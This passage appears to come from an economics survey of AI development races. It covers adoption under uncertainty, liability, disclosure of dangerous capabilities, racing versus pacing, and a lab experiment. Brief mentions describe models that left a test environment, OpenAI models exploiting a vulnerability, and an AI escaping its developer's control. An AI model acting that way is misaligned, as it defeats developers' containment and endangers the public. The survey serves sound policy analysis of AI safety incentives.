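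Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, studies a single planner who decides how widely to adopt AI and who discovers harm only through use. Wider use makes the harm more likely to come to light. In the running example, a safe system earns $1 billion and an unsafe one loses $3 billion. With these payoffs, a planner who could learn nothing would adopt at risks up to 25%, while one who learns from use and can reverse the decision would adopt fully at risks up to 40%. At a risk of 35%, for example, the first period loses $400 million on average. But the system has a 65% chance of proving safe and earning another $1 billion in the second period, and if it proves unsafe, the planner withdraws it and loses nothing more. The average result over both periods is a gain of $250 million.

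If adoption cannot be reversed, learning from use can lower or raise adoption, depending on the risk. At a risk of 20%, a planner who cannot learn adopts fully, while one who learns from use adopts only about two-thirds as widely, to limit the damage that would remain if the news were bad. At 27%, a planner who cannot learn does not adopt at all, while one who learns from use adopts at a little under half of full scale in the hope of good news.

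Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume instead that people learn about the danger as time passes, however little the technology is used. Society then doesn't need to adopt it in order to learn, and the risk that some uses will prove irreversible is a reason to go slowly. In their example, AI has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using AI at that point would be unable to give it up. Over 20 years without a disaster, the estimated risk falls from 20% to about 8%, and industries adopt AI one after another as it falls. The best path to full adoption takes about 40 years if AI raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, but almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%, because the potential damage grows with the technology's abilities.

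The two papers disagree mainly about what developers can learn without deployment, which varies with the hazard. Tests were enough to show OpenAI and Anthropic that their models could leave a test environment, as in the incidents they disclosed in July 2026. Other harms depend on how people respond to a system. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that looks harmless at first but changes people's behavior once it is widely used. A laboratory test could easily miss that, so a developer would learn more from a rival's deployment than from its own tests.

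Both arguments depend on whether a developer can withdraw a system, and Choi and colleagues assume that it can do so with no lasting harm. If it could not, a lone firm in the running example would accept a risk of at most 25%, rather than 40%. Acemoglu and Lensman doubt that schools could remove language models from secondary education even if the models turned out to harm learning. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, cannot recall the copies. News of a rival's failure is less useful to such a developer because it can no longer act on much of what it learns.

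*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that can offer its system to a small group of users, see what happens, and then either expand the release or end it. The paper's example is Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. A limited release is worthwhile only because the developer can still end it. Otherwise, the regulator would have to allow or forbid the system at the start. Without regulation, a developer tests on too many people because it ignores most of the harm to non-users.

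### Liability as a remedy

Liability affects how much news of a failure can change a developer's plans. In the running example, a follower with a clean test and no news of its rival deploys unless its liability exceeds $4.7 billion. If ρ is 0.8, news of the rival's failure lowers that threshold to $330 million, so the news changes the follower's decision when its liability is between those two figures. If ρ is 0.1, the news changes the decision only when liability is between $3.4 billion and $4.7 billion. A developer that expects to pay less than $330 million would deploy even at a risk of 75%.

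Making the developer pay for all the harm it causes is not the answer in this model. If society suffers harm D from an unsafe system and customers gain C for each dollar of profit from a safe one, Choi and colleagues show that the right liability is

L = D/(1 + C).

Suppose that an unsafe system does $9 billion of harm, and that a safe one is worth $1 billion to its developer and $2 billion to customers. The developer receives a third of the benefit, so it should pay for a third of the harm, or $3 billion. If it had to pay for all of the harm, it would accept a risk of at most 10%, although society would do best to accept up to 25%.

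Even the right liability does not prevent a race. The firms in the earlier table face a liability of $3 billion and still deploy too early when a lone early entrant keeps 90% of the market. Choi and colleagues therefore propose reducing the first-mover advantage, for instance through public support for models with published weights. They also propose giving academic researchers more computing power and data to make AI systems less alike. Where such measures fall short, they see a case for regulating risky systems directly.

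The first two proposals have drawbacks. Nobody can withdraw a published AI model, but the economic model's results depend on withdrawal. Greater variety would weaken the incentive to race, but it would also make each failure less informative to other developers. Gans points out that variety also gives regulators something safer to turn to after a failure. Nuclear power lacked that advantage because early reactor designs followed military needs and later designs built on the early ones.

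Guerreiro and colleagues are more skeptical of liability. In their model, charging developers for the harm they cause works if developers and the rest of society agree about the risk. A developer that is too optimistic expects to pay little and deploys too readily. A developer that is certain its system is harmless would not respond to a rival's failure either, since Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. Liability is also less effective if payments cannot exceed the developer's revenue, because the developer then ignores any damage beyond that amount.

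A charge set in advance, based on the regulator's estimate of the harm, avoids some of these problems. But it would have to be higher for optimistic developers to correct for their optimism, so developers would pretend to be pessimists. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator limit the number of users at first and then, depending on the results, approve a wider release or order the system's withdrawal. This works without the regulator knowing what developers believe. Guerreiro and colleagues' model has only one developer, so it does not address whether one company's failure should count against another's application. The reasoning of Choi and colleagues implies that it should count heavily if the two systems are alike and hardly at all if they are not.

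The case for regulation over liability is not settled. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares policies for technologies that can develop along several paths, and finds that liability outperforms restrictions set in advance in many scenarios. Even Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability does well when developers know much more about the risks than regulators do, the two sides broadly agree about those risks, and courts can enforce the damages.

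## Why a safety warning can speed up a rival

In the models of Keller and Rady and of Choi and colleagues, every failure becomes public immediately. In practice, a developer often decides whether to disclose a problem, and outsiders can learn from that decision.

Ding models a developer that may find proof that its system has a dangerous capability, such as the ability to detect security holes in widely used software. If the developer publishes a warning, defenders take precautions, such as repairing the software. The warning proves the danger but doesn't reveal how far the developer's research has advanced. A rival sees the warning and either keeps to its planned schedule or accelerates, for instance by bringing forward a training run.

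### When the rival accelerates

The developer is advanced if it has passed a technical milestone but a rival could still catch up. Advanced projects produce dangerous capabilities more often, so a warning is indirect evidence that the developer is advanced. In Ding's numerical example, a fifth of all projects yield proof of a danger. Of those projects, 70% are advanced, compared with 10% of the rest.

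The payoffs in the example have no units, but they are plausible in hundreds of millions of dollars. Accelerating then earns the rival $1 billion if the developer is advanced, because the rival might otherwise lose a market that it could still win, and nothing if the developer is not. It costs $300 million in either case. A confirmed danger adds another $300 million, because rushed research is then more likely to end in an accident that hurts the rival too. After a warning, the rival therefore accelerates only if it thinks the developer is at least 60% likely to be advanced. In general, this threshold is

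u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L),

where v_H and v_L are the gains from accelerating against an advanced and a less advanced developer, c is the cost of accelerating, and h is the extra cost when the danger is confirmed.

Without any news, the rival sees a 22% chance that the developer is advanced and would lose $140 million on average by accelerating. If every developer with proof published it, a warning would raise that estimate to 70%, and the rival would gain $100 million on average by accelerating. The rival knows that rushing has become more dangerous, but what it learns about the developer's progress affects its decision more.

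### Why advanced developers stay silent

Not all developers with proof publish it. Preparing a warning costs money because the developer has to validate the finding and remove details that would help attackers. In the example, this cost ranges from nothing to $1.2 billion, and only the developer knows it. An advanced developer has a valuable lead to protect, so it loses $300 million if the rival accelerates, while a less advanced one loses $100 million. Advanced developers therefore stay silent more often.

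The benefit of warning is $400 million in one version of the example and $700 million in another. In both, $75 million is the developer's own gain from a lower risk of accidents, and the rest is an outside reward, such as a subsidy, legal protection or good publicity. With the lower reward, a developer facing a preparation cost of $300 million would publish the warning if it were less advanced but stay silent if it were advanced, even with the same evidence of danger.

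The rival knows this, so it discounts the warning. At the lower reward, if the rival accelerated after every warning, so few advanced developers would publish that they would account for only 44% of warnings. If it never accelerated, they would account for 70%. Accelerating is worthwhile for the rival only if their share is above 60%. In equilibrium, it accelerates after 60.61% of warnings, which keeps the share at exactly 60% and leaves the rival indifferent between accelerating and not. The table also covers the higher reward and a case in which developers can report confidentially.

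| | Lower reward | Higher reward | Lower reward, with a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced developers with proof that warn publicly | 18% | 33% | 21% |
| Advanced developers with proof that report confidentially | not possible | not possible | 10% |
| Less advanced developers with proof that warn publicly | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Chance that a public warning comes from an advanced developer | 60% | 61% | 60% |
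| Public warnings that trigger acceleration | 60.61% | 100% | 8.33% |
| Change in the risk of an accident, in percentage points | −0.0244 | +0.0767 | −0.1593 |

Defenders' responses to a warning lower the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, but any acceleration the warning triggers raises it by 4 points. Warnings therefore reduce risk as long as fewer than 75% of them trigger acceleration. The overall effect is small because only 4% to 8% of projects lead to a public warning. If nobody could warn, the risk would be 3.6%.

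These results assume that the rival takes into account that advanced developers stay silent. A rival that overlooked this would put the chance at 70% and accelerate every time. At the lower reward, warnings would then raise the risk by 0.027 points instead of lowering it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) similarly argue in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that overestimating a competitor's capability can lead to too much investment in performance, which increases risk.

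Advanced developers might also be more willing to warn than others. *Signaling Long-Term Information Using Short-Term Forecasts* (Zhou, 2025) describes a similar case in company finance. When managers publish a short-term earnings forecast, investors come to expect more forecasts, which is a problem for managers if the company's long-term prospects are poor. Companies with good prospects are therefore more likely to publish, and the mere existence of a forecast predicts their performance for up to three years. Similarly, a developer that warns about one model may face awkward questions if it says nothing about the next. If this made advanced developers more willing to warn than others, over 70% of warnings in Ding's example would come from them, and the rival would always accelerate.

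### Rewards and the guarantee of lower risk

Ding shows that the warnings developers choose to publish without an outside reward reduce the risk of an accident. The developer in the example would lose $2.5 billion in an accident, so the 3-point reduction in risk from precautions is worth $75 million. Acceleration adds 4 points, which costs the developer $100 million, plus another $200 million in lost business if it is advanced. It would therefore stay silent if it were certain its rival would accelerate, and would publish only if it expected the precautions to prevent more harm than the rival's haste would cause. With no reward, only 11% of warnings trigger acceleration, and the risk falls by 0.0202 points.

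The guarantee depends on both effects concerning the same accident and on the developer suffering the same loss whichever company causes it. Suppose instead that the developer bears only a quarter of the harm from its rival's haste. A less advanced developer would then gain $75 million from the precautions and lose $25 million if its rival were certain to speed up. It would publish whenever preparing the warning cost less than $50 million, even though each warning raised the risk by a percentage point.

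The guarantee also fails if publicity from a warning attracts customers or investors, because the developer may then publish the warning even when it increases the danger. OpenAI's chief executive in effect alleged such a reward when he called Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Claude Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing".

A modest outside reward for publishing warnings can still reduce the risk, because a developer deciding whether to warn ignores the rival's potential loss, which is $10 billion per accident in the example. The risk falls most, by 0.0394 points, when the reward is about $170 million. Above $420 million, more than 75% of warnings lead the rival to speed up, and publishing them does more harm than good.

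An official who judged such a reward by the published warnings would see little sign that the race was intensifying. As long as the rival accelerates only some of the time, a larger reward draws in more advanced developers, and the rival accelerates just often enough to keep their share at 60%. If rivals differ in their costs, that share rises slightly with the reward, but by less than it would if rivals did not react. Ding suggests comparing public warnings with confidential records of everything developers found, held by an oversight body or an outside evaluator.

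If there is no reward for warning, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody warns, because everyone assumes that a warning could come only from an advanced developer and would certainly lead a rival to accelerate. Ding considers this equilibrium fragile. A less advanced developer has more to gain from warning than an advanced one, so a rival that received an unexpected warning should attribute it to a less advanced developer and keep to its schedule.

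### Confidential reports

Suppose developers can also report to defenders without the rival's knowledge, but this lowers the risk by only 2 points because fewer defenders hear of it. An advanced developer that reports confidentially gives up $25 million but avoids a possible loss of $300 million. It is indifferent between public and confidential reporting when a public warning has an 8.33% chance of triggering acceleration. If the chance were any higher, all advanced developers would report confidentially, and the rival would have no reason to react to public warnings. The chance that a public warning triggers acceleration therefore falls from 60.61% to 8.33%, more developers of both kinds report, and the reduction in risk is more than six times as large.

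The calculation assumes that nothing leaks. Many defenders are technology companies that may build competing AI models themselves, so the channel could inform the rivals it is meant to exclude. The rival in Ding's model also decides only how fast to proceed. It cannot check or fix its own system, so withholding the warning does not make that system less safe. But if a real rival's system shares the flaw, confidentiality withholds the news that would lead it to check.

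Compulsory reporting would stop developers from choosing which findings to withhold, but if the reports were public, it would also encourage rivals to speed up. In the example, the risk would rise by 0.2 points if every developer had to publish its proof, because the rival would accelerate each time. It would fall by 0.4 points if every developer had to report confidentially instead. Both figures depend on developers looking for dangers as hard as before. But a company has more reason to investigate its products if it is allowed to publish good results and hide bad ones, as Polinsky and Shavell (2012) explain in *Mandatory versus voluntary disclosure of product risks*. A duty to disclose could therefore reduce testing so much that companies would have few findings to report.

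### Will a rival chase or give up?

A rival speeds up only if it believes it can still catch up. Research on patent races includes cases where a company announces progress to discourage others. Kocourek, in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, finds that a firm gains from revealing a breakthrough only if research is costly and its rival has not already revealed one. *Strategic R and D success announcements* (1995) models a two-stage research race in which firms announce an initial success if it comes early but conceal it if it comes late.

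Zhang (2023) used data on individual clinical trials and found that drug companies invested less in a field after a strong rival disclosed that it had started an early-phase trial there, and more after a weak rival did. If AI developers behave similarly, a warning from a clear leader could slow others down, while the same warning from a company they had thought was behind could speed them up. Ding's model would then apply best to closely matched developers.

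### Publishing failures in a race to invest

Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2021), in *Negative results in science*, study the opposite kind of news. Two firms consider the same project, such as a new type of drug, and only the first to invest can profit from it. While they wait, each may privately discover that the project is bad. The paper examines whether the firms should have to publish such discoveries.

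In one of their numerical examples, the prize is $1 billion and the investment is $700 million, so a firm must be at least 70% sure that a project is good to break even. Only half of all projects are good, so no firm invests at the start. If a project is bad, each firm discovers this at an average rate of 0.8 times a year.

If the firms could not change their plans, publishing failures would prevent a lot of waste. Suppose that 50 of 100 projects are bad, and that both firms were committed to investing after about 13 months unless they had heard bad news. If the firms hid their failures, 34 of the bad projects would go ahead at one firm or both. If they published them, a failure at either firm would stop both, and only 9 would go ahead.

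But racing firms change their plans. When failures are public, each firm learns twice as fast, and after about six months with no sign of trouble it is 70% sure that a project is good. Neither firm waits longer, because the other would invest first. By then, 21 of the 50 bad projects have shown no sign of trouble, and the firms invest in them.

When failures are private, a firm that is ahead has to consider why its rival has not invested. The rival may have found a flaw and dropped out without disclosing it. Economists call this a *winner's curse*, because winning the race is a sign that the prize may be worthless. Both firms therefore wait for more evidence. Neither invests before about 13 months, and half of their investments come after 16 months. They still invest in 21 of the 50 bad projects.

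Firms fund the same number of bad projects whether or not failures are published, because competition eliminates profit. In either case, they invest when they are exactly 70% sure a project is good, and since they eventually fund all 50 good projects, they must also fund about 21 bad ones. Publishing failures only makes them invest sooner.

Whether that is harmful depends on how the investments affect everyone else. If each failure costs society an extra $1 billion, for example through a drug's side effects, an investment with a 70% chance of success does $300 million of harm on average, and society is better off if it comes later. Earlier investment is better for society if successes have large benefits for others. More competitors make the difference larger. Four firms with public results would invest after only about three months.

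Paying firms to publish failures does not slow them down when they are racing against rivals. A firm without rivals would wait longer if it were paid for each failure it published, because waiting would give it more chances to find one. In a race, however, the fear of being overtaken determines how long a firm waits.

The published version, *Information disclosure in preemption races* (2025), shows why firms prefer to hide their failures. Suppose one firm in the example publishes its failures and the other hides them. The secretive firm learns from both sets of results, while its rival learns only from its own and needs at least 13 months to become 70% sure. By then the secretive firm is 84% sure, and it has had no reason to hurry. It expects a profit of $86 million, and its rival expects none. If both published or both hid their failures, neither would make a profit.

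When coming second earns little, a rule that pushes both firms equally towards publication can reduce their joint profit, because the firm that could previously wait no longer can. Publication is more useful when coming second pays well, because firms can act on what they learn without rushing. Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that governments should make races less one-sided before they demand more openness.

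The best available test only partly supports this theory. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, examines a 2017 American rule that strengthened the duty to publish clinical trial results. Companies had indeed been hiding failures. After the rule, the share of mid-stage trials with published results rose from 60% to 75% for unsuccessful trials and from 85% to 92% for successful ones. But development slowed down, with the median mid-stage trial taking about 900 days, compared with 700 before the rule, and companies were slower to follow one trial with the next.

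Cunningham and colleagues attribute the slowdown to companies waiting for each other's results. Drug companies have to pay for evidence, so they can save money by using each other's results, whereas firms in the race model receive free evidence as time passes. Other changes after 2017 could explain part of the slowdown. Still, after the rule took effect, but not before, companies were less likely to start a trial when related trials had finished but not yet reported results. AI developers also pay for their tests, but they may have less time to wait.

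### When the news is an accident

A disclosed AI accident, like a failed project, can warn others about a danger they share. It can also reveal something about the developer's progress, depending on how it happened. OpenAI's models exploited a vulnerability in July 2026, which is evidence of their skill as well as of poor containment. The open connection in Anthropic's tests is better evidence about the company's procedures than about its progress.

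Suppose an accident in Ding's example confirms a danger but is equally likely at advanced and less advanced developers. The rival would then still put the chance that the developer is advanced at 22%. Accelerating would now lose the rival $380 million on average, up from $140 million before the accident, so it has more reason to keep to its schedule. It would accelerate only if the accident also gave it an opportunity worth more than $380 million, for instance by keeping the developer's product off the market for several months. Ding's model does not include such opportunities, so it cannot show how often they would outweigh the danger.

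Rewards for reporting are also less risky when the report is about an accident than when it warns of a capability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends combining reporting systems with incentives such as safe harbors, which shield companies from some legal consequences if they report. In Ding's model, a safe harbor for a capability warning counts as an outside reward, which could provoke a race if it were too generous. If an accident reveals no progress, the rival does not accelerate, and each additional report that prompts precautions lowers the risk.

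Developers have other reasons to keep accidents quiet. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), companies hide what their investigations find because it could be used as evidence of negligence. The most careless developers would then have the most to hide, and rivals would hear disproportionately about accidents at careful ones. Strong competitors can also discourage openness. *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* finds that drug companies became 13% less likely to report their trial results after a competitor's drug won approval.

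Removing the developer's name from a safety report could let rivals learn about a flaw without learning which company was ahead or in trouble. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to European aviation, where the law requires reports of safety incidents, protects the people who make them from punishment, and removes identifying details. But there are many airlines and only a few companies that build the most advanced AI models, so a report detailed enough to help a rival find the same flaw might also identify the developer.

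## Models of racing and restraint

In most of the models so far, including the deployment model of Choi and colleagues, a rival's failures do not harm a firm. But some dangers of AI could harm every developer, whoever caused them. If an AI model escaped its developer's control and did enough damage, governments might shut down the whole industry. Where such dangers exist, each firm would benefit from its rivals' caution as well as its own.

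Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman began the formal study of races between AI developers in 2016 with a model in which each developer decides once how much safety to give up for speed, and so cannot respond to a rival's restraint. After several heads of AI companies called for pacing in 2026, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. The paper examines when the firms would hold back without a regulator.

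### How dangerous a race must be before firms hold back

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster may strike at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. Firms that pace keep their capability exactly at the threshold.

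A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together. Suppose that α is 0.3, β is 0.2 and g is 0.5, with time in years. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 10% a year. If both pace, they advance half as fast, so their profits grow by about 5% a year without any danger. Racing together therefore gains them 5 points of growth a year, and it is worthwhile only if the risk of disaster is below 5% a year. This is the lower of the paper's two cutoffs,

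(1 − g)(α − β).

The upper cutoff for a firm whose rival races no matter what is (1 − g)α, or 15% a year in the example. If that firm slows to the pace of safety, it gives up half of the 30% annual growth from its own progress.

The table shows what each firm's future profits are worth today if the firms start level with each other and with the threshold, each earns $1 billion a year at first, and both discount the future at 20% a year.

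| Annual risk of disaster above the threshold | Both race | Both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $7.7 billion | $6.7 billion | only racing |
| 7% | $5.9 billion | $6.7 billion | racing or pacing |
| 20% | $3.3 billion | $6.7 billion | only pacing |

At 3%, an agreement to pace would not last, because either firm could secure at least $7.7 billion by racing, whatever its rival did.

The cutoffs in the table apply when the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. If the risk grows with distance, they apply to the *effective hazard*, the constant risk that would make racing worth the same. Patient firms are then more willing to pace, because they give more weight to the dangerous later years of a race. Faster safety progress also makes firms more willing to pace, because they give up less speed by doing so. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, the cutoffs in the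 example would fall to 2% and 6%.

The firms cannot influence the safety threshold, so the model covers pauses but not checks or repairs. If staff could work on safety during a pause, restraint would be more attractive than it is in the model. The same would be true if firms cared about the harm a disaster did to other people, since the firms in the model count only their own lost profits.

### A disclosed incident as news about the hazard

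The firms in the model know the hazard from the start, so they would learn nothing from an incident. A disclosure might matter if the model is extended to firms that are unsure of the hazard. Suppose the annual risk is either 1% or 11%, and a disclosed incident raises the chance of the higher figure from 20% to 60%, as in the earlier example of two developers. The expected risk then rises from 3% to 7% a year, and the value of racing to each firm falls from $8.2 billion to $6.5 billion, slightly less than the $6.7 billion from pacing.

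A less informative incident that raised the chance of the higher figure only to 50% would not have been enough, because racing would still be worth $6.9 billion. The expected risk has to reach about 6.6% in this example, rather than 5%, because most of the profit from racing comes from the cases in which the danger turns out to be low. The calculation leaves out what the firms might learn during the race.

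An incident could also show firms that they have already passed the safety threshold, because in the model a disaster can happen only after capability has crossed it. Any pause would then have to last until safety caught up, and the firms' existing systems would remain dangerous in the meantime. At a known risk of 7% a year, two evenly matched firms would pause if safety needed less than about 14 months to catch up, and race if it needed longer. At 12% a year, they would accept a pause of almost three years. Firms are therefore more willing to pause after learning that the danger is greater than they thought, but less willing after learning that safety research is further behind.

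### Why racing can continue

Between the two cutoffs, both firms prefer that both pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. A firm that is level with a racing rival cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival's capability will still exceed the threshold. A firm that is ahead can reduce it, but only until the rival catches up.

In one example, the leader is on the safety threshold, its lead is worth six months of racing, and the annual risk is 7%. If it paces while its rival races, the rival catches up after a year. With initial profits of $1 billion a year, the leader can expect $5.9 billion if it races immediately. If it paces, it can expect $6.1 billion if the rival joins it after catching up, but only $5.5 billion if the rival keeps racing. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if the leader thinks the rival is at least 68% likely to join it. News of an incident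 can convince the leader that the danger is serious without convincing it that its rival will slow down.

A larger lead makes restraint less attractive to the leader, because in the paper's pacing strategy the firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader gives up its whole lead. In the example, a leader more than about eight months ahead would race even if it were certain its rival would eventually pace. If the annual risk were 12%, the leader would give up a lead of about three years. If the risk were above the upper cutoff of 15%, it would give up a lead of any size.

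Firms can also sustain restraint by threatening to race. Each firm paces as long as both have always paced, and races forever after any breach. Below the upper cutoff, where the threat is credible, this works whenever pacing is worth more to each firm than mutual racing. No regulator has to enforce it, but each firm must be able to see a breach.

### Hidden progress

A firm may not see a breach until its rival deploys the resulting model. If that takes a year, the rival gains a lasting lead equal to six months of racing.

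The greater the danger, the longer firms can take to discover each other's progress and still sustain pacing. In the example, they must discover it within about 4 months if the annual risk is 5.5%, within 17 months if it is 7%, and within about 4 years if it is 10%. Above 15%, they can sustain pacing however long the delay. A disclosed incident that raised the estimated risk could therefore make restraint possible between firms that see little of each other's work. But in this part of the model, a system becomes dangerous only when the firm deploys it, which was not true of OpenAI's research prototype in July 2026.

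*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by having an evaluator such as the nonprofit METR work inside the company. In Ding's model, evidence that a developer is ahead can make a rival hurry. Here, a developer has less reason to race in secret because it knows that its rival could see such evidence and would respond.

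### When stopping is permanent

In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said that they would favor slowing down if their competitors did the same. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with these remarks and examines why firms that all want to stop might fail to. In its model, only advancing the technology is dangerous. Each firm can stop only once, and when both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning money from what they have built.

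If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. At some level of technology, each firm would stop if its rival had stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes further. The argument also works with more than two firms, as long as they all see each other stop.

When news travels slowly, a firm that stops first may fall behind while its unaware rival keeps racing, so the danger remains. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. With shorter delays, both eventually stop, but each would prefer that the other stop first, so they overshoot the limit.

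Faster news can also make restraint harder if firms do not trust each other. In one version of the model, each firm fears that its rival will never stop racing. In the paper's numerical example, racing would lead to a disaster after a year on average. If each firm sees an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, the outcome depends on how long the news takes to arrive, as follows.

| Average time to learn that a rival has stopped | What firms willing to stop can do |
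|---|---|
| 2.5 years | both stop at once, or neither ever stops |
| 1 year | neither ever stops |
| 6 months | stopping at once is possible again |

If a firm needs 2.5 years to confirm that its rival has stopped racing, continuing to race until then carries a high risk of disaster, so the firm may prefer to stop at an agreed time. With a delay of one year, waiting for proof is safer, so both firms are tempted to wait and neither stops. With a delay of six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival will soon follow. A small improvement in monitoring could therefore undo an agreement that a larger improvement would have strengthened. The risk of disaster in this example is extreme, so the exact delays are a poor guide to how AI companies would behave.

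Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where the systems firms have already built remain dangerous after development stops. A firm's decision then depends on how much further development would add to that danger. Suppose that a firm discounts the future at 10% a year, and that developing for another year would raise its profits by 15% and the annual risk of disaster by 2 percentage points. If its current systems are safe, the added risk reduces the value of its future profits by about 20%, so it stops. If they already carry an annual risk of 10%, its future profits are worth only half as much, and the same 2 points reduce that value by about 10%, so it continues.

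An incident that exposed a lasting danger in existing systems could prolong a race, while one that suggested the next generation would be much more dangerous would shorten it. This effect depends on the danger being permanent. If safety research can eventually remove the danger, as in the model with a safety threshold, firms have more reason to pause.

### More competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while competing to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and a catastrophe is more likely when it does.

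When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In a simplified example, five equally matched firms compete, the winner gains $100 billion if all goes well, and a catastrophe costs every firm $100 billion. If the chance of a catastrophe is 60%, even the winner expects to lose $20 billion. But a firm that drops out expects to lose $60 billion, because one of the others will build AGI anyway. Staying in gives it a one in five chance of winning, which reduces its expected loss to $52 billion.

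Now suppose that the estimated chance of a catastrophe was 40% until a rival disclosed an incident. The news reduces what a firm gains by staying in the race from $12 billion to $8 billion, but no firm drops out. If all five had agreed to stop, each would have avoided an expected loss of $52 billion. The example assumes that one firm's departure would not make the race safer, which is less plausible when there are only two or three firms.

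Giving each firm more computing power or money always brings AGI sooner. It also makes a catastrophe less likely when the number of firms is below the critical number, because they can spend more on safety, but more likely when the number is above it. A rule that limited every developer's computing power after an incident could therefore reduce safety in an industry with few firms.

The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which competitors respond to a firm's convincing commitment to safety by slowing down too, which can leave all the firms better off. On this reasoning, a developer that responded to its own incident with a lasting and visible shift towards safety could make its rivals more cautious. If they expected only a short pause, they would have less reason to slow down.

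Economists disagree about whether more competitors always make a race more dangerous. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) models players whose activity threatens all of them if it passes an unknown limit. The danger arises once there are two players, but adding more makes them less reckless. All the players end up at the same level of activity, and only the most reckless player's incentives determine which levels are possible. In such a race, a disclosure that alarmed every developer except the most reckless one might not slow any of them down.

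### What firms know about each other's capability

A disclosed incident may also reveal how capable a rival is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* compares races in which competitors know each other's capability with races in which each knows only its own. In its model, two states developing a dangerous military technology each decide how much performance to give up for safety. Companies face a similar choice. The state with better performance is more likely to win, and the winner's safety level is the chance that it avoids a disaster affecting both.

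How a competitor responds to learning its rival's capability depends on the gap between them. Suppose that losing is as bad as a disaster and that a lead of half a unit in performance gives an 88% chance of winning, where one unit is the performance a competitor gives up by choosing complete safety. If the competitors know that they are equally capable, the model's equations imply that each chooses a safety level of 50%, so half of all races end in disaster. If they know that one is a full unit more capable, the stronger one chooses complete safety and still wins 78% of the time. The weaker one takes more risk, with a safety level of 32%, but it seldom wins, so only 15% of races end in disaster.

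Races are more dangerous when a small lead is more decisive. If a lead of half a unit gave only a 73% chance of winning, luck would matter so much that two equal competitors would both choose complete safety. On average across close and distant pairs, a race is safer when capabilities are public than when they are private, unless small leads are highly decisive. When they are, the extra risk that public knowledge creates between close competitors outweighs the caution it creates between distant ones.

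Mistaken beliefs about a rival can matter as much as the true gap between competitors. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the American atomic bomb project, which began partly out of fear that Germany would succeed first. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Similarly, an AI developer that overestimates its rival could slow down after a disclosure shows that the rival's system does not work.

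The papers differ on whether close rivals are more cautious. In the one-time choice that Emery-Xu and colleagues study, a close rival gives a developer reason to cut safety, because a small gain in performance could decide the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader with a close rival has less to lose from restraint, because its lead is small and the rival can respond with restraint too. Two closely matched AI developers could therefore become either more careful or more reckless after the same incident, depending on whether they can see and respond to each other's restraint before one of them wins.

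## Experiments with people and language models

Researchers can test some of the models' predictions in the laboratory, where they control what each player knows about the danger and the rival. The players are mostly students and online volunteers competing for small sums, so their choices are better evidence of how people react to a rival than of how companies react.

### A race between two companies

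Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. Each round, both players chose simultaneously between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an unsafe one moved it a step and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. Two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each, while an unsafe player facing a safe one earned 2.4 and left the other with 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

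The winner could still suffer a setback that wiped out all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk that players knew and that was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Tied players each faced their own risk, and a player who lost the race faced none.

Two players who always chose unsafe development could expect about 61 points each when the maximum risk was 10%, 27 when it was 60%, and 7 when it was 90%. If both always chose safe development, they could expect 59 each. But a player could beat an opponent who always chose safe development by choosing unsafe development just once. In a nine-round race, that one choice raised the player's expected earnings from 59 points to 99, even when the maximum risk was 90%.

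The main analysis covers 338 players and their 2,888 choices after the first round. Players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare only the 60% and 90% levels, and expected more caution at 90%. They found no difference between the two, and their figures make a drop in unsafe choices of more than about 6 percentage points unlikely.

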